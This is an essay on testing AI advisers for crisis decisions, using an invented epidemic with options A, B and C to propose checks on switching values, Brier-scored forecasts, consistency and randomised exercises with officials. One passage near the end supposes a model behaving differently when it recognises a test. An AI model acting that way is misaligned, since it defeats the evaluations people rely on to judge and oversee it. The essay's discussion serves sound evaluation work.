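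Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the benchmark underrates models. They asked models to write the marking criteria instead of answering the dilemmas. The criteria written by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers' criteria contained, although the same models' answers had scored only 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule about generality. When they rewrote those criteria, models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average.

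A score that changes so much when someone edits the mark scheme is a poor basis for choosing an adviser. Zhu and Lazar's results also suggest that listing considerations is easy. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, covered 81% of the philosophers' points. A test of crisis advice should therefore award most of its marks for how an adviser uses the considerations.

### Completeness of options and harms

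A fuller test of crisis advice is still only a proposal. It could use hundreds of invented crises like the epidemic example, each with different numbers, and apply six checks to the advice.

Testers can check whether the adviser finds the options and harms that matter. To test for options, they could put a clue in the background papers, such as a memo mentioning that the region's laboratories have spare capacity, and see whether the adviser suggests fast testing. To test for harms, a panel could agree in advance on a list that the adviser should identify. The panel should include people who would bear the harms, such as a restaurant worker and a hospital patient, because officials and models may leave out the same groups.

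*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares the values behind the alternatives that people and models propose when a dilemma offers only two options. When the model was an adviser, protection and justice were the most common values for both people and GPT-5. Freedom was behind 6% of the human alternatives, 2.7% of GPT-5's and 1.3% of Llama 3.3's. The gap is small and may be due to chance, but it is worth checking for in a test about closures.

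An adviser can cover everything on the panel's list by writing ten pages. MoReBench has a stricter version that lowers the scores of long answers, and a crisis test could score only the first 250 words.

### Correct switching values

An ordinary program can check the switching values. Testers can generate as many cases as they like, including some where the usual formula gives the wrong answer.

Suppose option B cost £4bn instead of £2bn. Moving from A to B would then cost £1.4m per death prevented, and moving from B to C about £1.33m. An adviser who copied the usual format would write that B is best if preventing a death is worth more than £1.4m but less than £1.33m, which is impossible. On average, B is never the best option. The correct advice is to choose A if preventing a death is worth less than £1.375m and C if it is worth more.

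Other test cases could include a dominated option, one cost given per year and another per month, or an official value given in an earlier year's prices. The program should also test whether the figures in the adviser's table match those in its text.

### Forecasts and the Brier score

Testers can grade probabilities with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

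Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability the adviser gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If an adviser gives a severe epidemic a 25% chance and the epidemic is mild, the forecast's squared-error score is 0.25², or about 0.06. If the epidemic is severe, the score is 0.75², or about 0.56. A single epidemic therefore cannot show whether 25% was a good forecast. If the adviser gave the same forecast for 20 epidemics and five were severe, the 25% would match how often severe epidemics occurred.

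| Forecast (invented cases) | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 60% every time | 0.31 |
| 10% every time | 0.21 |
| 25% every time | 0.19 |
| 70% for the five severe epidemics, 10% for the others | 0.03 |

The third forecaster is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one epidemic from another, and so scores far worse than the fourth, who can. The score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate, because someone who believes the chance is 25% gets the best expected score by saying 25%.

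No government can wait for 20 epidemics to test an adviser, so the test questions have to be smaller and more frequent, such as whether more than 200 patients will be in hospital on Friday. When the adviser gives a range for a quantity, testers can count how often the true value falls inside it. In EpiWorld, ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained about 68%, which Memon and colleagues treat as a reason not to take the ranges literally.

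The Brier score doesn't measure whether a forecasting error changes the decision. At the British workplace value, B is the best option until the chance of a severe epidemic reaches about 35%. Saying 25% when the right figure is 30% still leads to B, but the same five-point error leads to the wrong option if the adviser says 33% when the right figure is 38%. The test should therefore also record how often a forecasting error led to the wrong option.

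Some of the factual questions should have surprising answers. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), which drew its cases from published research in economics and social science, found that models systematically failed on policies with counter-intuitive effects. A good question would be how much stay-at-home orders contributed to the fall in customer visits to American shops, since they played only a small part.

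### Consistency

Because models are prone to framing effects and omission bias, the testers should ask about the same epidemic in several ways:

- in terms of deaths, then in terms of lives saved;
- with the options in a different order or under different letters;
- with and without a hint, such as "I'm minded to keep things open";
- as "Should we close?" and as "Should we stay open?"

Testers would then count how often rewording changed the options, figures, thresholds or recommendation. The reworded version has to give exactly the same information. For example, "C saves 10,600 lives compared with A in a severe epidemic" is equivalent to the table's 15,000 deaths under A and 4,400 under C only if the reader still has one of those totals.

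Language models also give varying answers to the same question, so testers need to repeat the original wording as well. If the recommendation changes in 12 of 100 reworded cases and in 10 of 100 exact repeats, the wording has hardly mattered and the adviser is erratic, which is also a serious fault. *Street-Level AI* (2025) found models inconsistent when prioritising homeless people for help without explicit information about risk. Their rankings had little or no relation to official scoring systems, and some ran the opposite way.

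### A real change in priorities

An adviser that answers "B" to everything passes every consistency test, so the testers also need to change an input that should alter the advice. For example, if the most the official would spend to prevent a death rises from £0.4m to £5m, the advice should move from A to C.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured how models weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary hospital visits. They asked models how likely a patient was to need emergency care and, separately, whether to send the patient to hospital. If missing an emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a model should send anyone whose probability of needing emergency care is above 1/(1 + *r*), which is about 17% when *r* is 5. By comparing each model's probabilities with its decisions, the researchers could work out the *r* it was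 using.

When nobody stated a priority, the implied ratio varied widely between models, and within one model depending on how long it reasoned. Most of the capable models changed their decisions when the researchers specified a ratio. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction closely. Claude Fable 5 shifted its decisions in the right direction but not as far as asked, and some smaller models barely changed theirs if they could not reason first.

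The method can also help show whether an adviser misses emergencies because it judges risk poorly or because it gives too little weight to the harm of missing one. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of emergencies. The model reportedly behind it was good at ranking patients by risk. When Yamin and colleagues told that model to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than a wasted visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without extra false alarms. They could not reproduce the service exactly, and the model's priorities did not explain the whole gap, but much of the problem seems to have been an unstated value judgement about how to weigh the two harms.

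A similar test would work for the epidemic. Suppose the official would pay £1.5m to prevent a death. The adviser should then recommend C over B as long as C costs no more than £2.25bn extra. The testers could raise C's price step by step. If the adviser kept recommending C until the extra cost reached £3bn, it would be acting as if preventing a death were worth £2m.

### Declared value judgements

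The last check is whether the adviser states the values it used to reach its advice. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* uses a grader that assesses only the final recommendation and gives no credit for values that the text merely discusses. A crisis test could extract the recommendation in the same way, extract the declared value separately, and use a program to compare them. An adviser that declares £2m per death and recommends C has contradicted itself, unless it also says that it aims to avoid the largest regret.

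### Scoring two answers

Here are two replies to the head of the regional government, who has given the adviser the epidemic table but has not stated a priority. The first simply recommends C:

> Choose C and announce it tonight. If the epidemic is severe, lighter measures will leave thousands more people dead, whereas the economy can recover from strict ones.

The second gives thresholds and warnings:

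> On average, A is best if you would spend less than about £0.6m to prevent a death, B if you would spend between £0.6m and £2.7m, and C if you would spend more. This assumes a 25% chance of a severe epidemic. Three modelling teams put that chance between 15% and 40%. B costs £2bn and C costs £6bn. If you choose B and the epidemic is severe, about 3,600 more people will die than under C. If you choose C and the epidemic is mild, you will have spent £4bn more than under B to prevent about 800 deaths.

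A simple mark scheme could give each reply up to two points on six items.

| Item | Recommends C | Gives thresholds | Main reason for the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options and harms | 0 | 1 | The first gives no costs. The second leaves out A's cost and who would lose their income. |
| Switching values | 0 | 2 | Only the second has any, and they are correct. |
| Probability | 0 | 1 | The second gives a range but not its effect on the thresholds. |
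| Value judgement | 1 | 2 | The first clearly puts lives first, but not up to what cost. |
| Regret warnings | 0 | 2 | The first mentions only the regret that favours C. |
| Next step | 2 | 1 | The second does not mention that waiting a week adds 1,000 deaths. |
| Total out of 12 | 3 | 9 | |

The mark lost on probability matters because, if the most pessimistic team is right about the 40%, the upper threshold falls from £2.7m to about £2.1m, which is below the British workplace value.

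The totals partly reflect the preferences of whoever wrote the scheme. Someone who cared most about speed could triple the marks for the next step, which would narrow the gap to 7 against 11 out of 16. If the official had already said that preventing a death was worth £5m, the first reply would have named the right option and the second would have wasted time on A. If a dam were about to fail, a reply like the first would deserve nearly full marks. The scheme therefore has to vary with the case, and the testers should fix the version for each case before they see any replies. Testers can't judge consistency or the response to new priorities from one reply, so those checks need many replies.

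### How a test can mislead

Training data includes accounts of how past crises ended, so a model that advises an early lockdown for March 2020 may be drawing on the inquiries that followed. The prompts that Shi and colleagues published named the real states, and a model trained on later news could have matched the case counts to Texas in 2020. Testers can remove names and dates, change the numbers and then ask the model where and when the case took place. If it answers correctly, they should discard the case. Cases about invented diseases avoid this problem but have no real outcome to check against, so forecasting tests should use events that have not happened yet. Published questions also end up in training data, which is why half of MoReBench's cases are private.

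Graders have their own values, so one who would have chosen C may find the case for C better argued. The testers could recruit graders who disagree about closures and check whether their marks differ. They could also use a program to mark everything a program can mark. A language model is cheaper than a panel of graders. But the one used to grade MoReBench sometimes marks answers differently from experts, even on whether an answer meets a criterion, and it may share the values of the model it is grading.

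Bad advice can also turn out well. At £2m per death, B is the better choice on average, but C turns out better in one epidemic out of four. An adviser who recommended C before a severe epidemic would look wise. It is fairer to judge advice by what the adviser could have known at the time. In a simulation, testers can run the same decision hundreds of times, which reduces the effect of luck.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The epidemic example, with its round numbers and options labelled A, B and C, looks like an exam question, while a real request in a crisis might be half a sentence with several attachments. A ministry could write test cases the way its staff write and run them through the system they normally use. It could also apply the same checks to a sample of real exchanges from its records and see whether the scores are lower than on the test cases.

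Mark schemes that give points for mentioning uncertainty will produce AI advisers that mention it constantly. A statement like "The situation is evolving and all options carry risks" is true of every crisis, so it doesn't help anyone choose between options. The scheme should give credit for a caveat only if it names something that could change the choice, such as the chance of severe illness being above 35%. It should deduct marks for thresholds or ranges so vague that no outcome could show them to be wrong.

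### An exercise with officials

None of these checks shows whether officials decide better with the adviser's help. For that, researchers would have to run a randomised exercise with people who do the job. They could recruit emergency managers and senior officials, give each the epidemic papers and a deadline, and assign them at random to one of four kinds of briefing:

- a table of costs and deaths;
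- the same table with switching values and regret warnings;
- the table with a recommendation, which is B for half of the group and C for the other half;
- the table with switching values, then a question about what the official would spend to prevent a death, then a recommendation that fits the answer.

Each official should see only one kind, because someone who has learned to use switching values cannot unlearn them for the next case.

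*Comprehension* is the easiest outcome to measure. After deciding, the officials would put the papers away and answer questions such as how many more people die under B than under C in a severe epidemic. They could also explain their choice to an actor playing a journalist, since they would have to explain it to the press in a real crisis. Even if a briefing leads to good choices, it would do little for accountability if nobody can explain them.

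*Time to decide* needs more careful interpretation. If a week's delay adds 1,000 expected deaths, ten minutes adds about one, so spending ten more minutes on the papers is worthwhile if it gives even a small chance of avoiding a serious mistake. Those ten minutes might not be worthwhile when a dam is failing. The researchers should therefore include both slower crises and ones as urgent as a dam failure, and report decision times separately for each.

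To measure the *uptake of wrong advice*, testers would have to deliberately include some wrong advice. Cohen and colleagues used two measures that would transfer well. One is how often people agree with the AI system when it is right, and the other is how often they reject its answer and find the correct one when it is wrong. On the law school questions, people who saw only the system's answer scored 63% on the first and 28% on the second. With the system's written explanations, they scored 89% and 48%. Explanations improved both, which a single measure of "trust" would not have shown.

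In a choice between harms, the planted errors must be ones everyone would recognise as errors, such as a miscalculated threshold or a recommendation of C to someone who has said £1m. The researchers should tell participants beforehand that the adviser can make mistakes, and tell them afterwards which ones it made.

Recommending B to some officials and C to others, as in the South Korean pension experiment, measures a different effect. If 30% choose C when the adviser recommends B, and 55% when it recommends C, changing the recommendation has raised the share choosing C by 25 percentage points. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used a design that could refine this test. For each of 18 everyday dilemmas, a language model wrote four short replies, pairing each option with each of two values. In the epidemic, one reply could recommend C because it saves lives and another because a shorter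 outbreak would protect jobs later. Researchers could then see whether officials follow the recommended option or the value used to justify it.

The most important outcome to measure is how well each official's choice fits their own stated priorities. A few weeks before the exercise, each official would say roughly how much the region should spend to prevent a death and how much extra it should pay to avoid a very bad outcome. The researchers could work out which option those answers favour and count how many officials chose it. They should ask the same questions again afterwards, because people's answers are unsteady and because an adviser could achieve a perfect fit by changing what the officials want. If those who saw C recommended now value a life more highly than those who saw B recommended, the recommendation has changed their priorities as well as their choice.

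The exercise would need about 320 officials, 80 in each of four groups, to detect a rise from 60% to 80% in the share whose choice fits their priorities, by the usual statistical standards. The planned Sri Lankan trial has 60. Several regions could pool their staff, or the researchers could begin with two groups and give each person several crises.

Such an exercise should also feel like a crisis. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency preparedness, policymakers were dissatisfied with tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a scenario, because these exercises do not show clearly how one group's actions affect another's. Language models could play the employers, hospitals and journalists who react to each decision. But according to the study, such simulations vary from run to run and are hard to validate. It would be safer to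 script the main events and let the models improvise only the conversations, so that every group in the trial faces the same epidemic.

Developers update their models every few months, and a trial with 320 officials takes longer than that to organise. The trial should therefore compare kinds of briefing, because their effects may well stay the same when the model changes. The automatic checks can be repeated whenever the developer changes the model or a contractor changes its instructions, and a ministry should not let officials use the new version until it passes.
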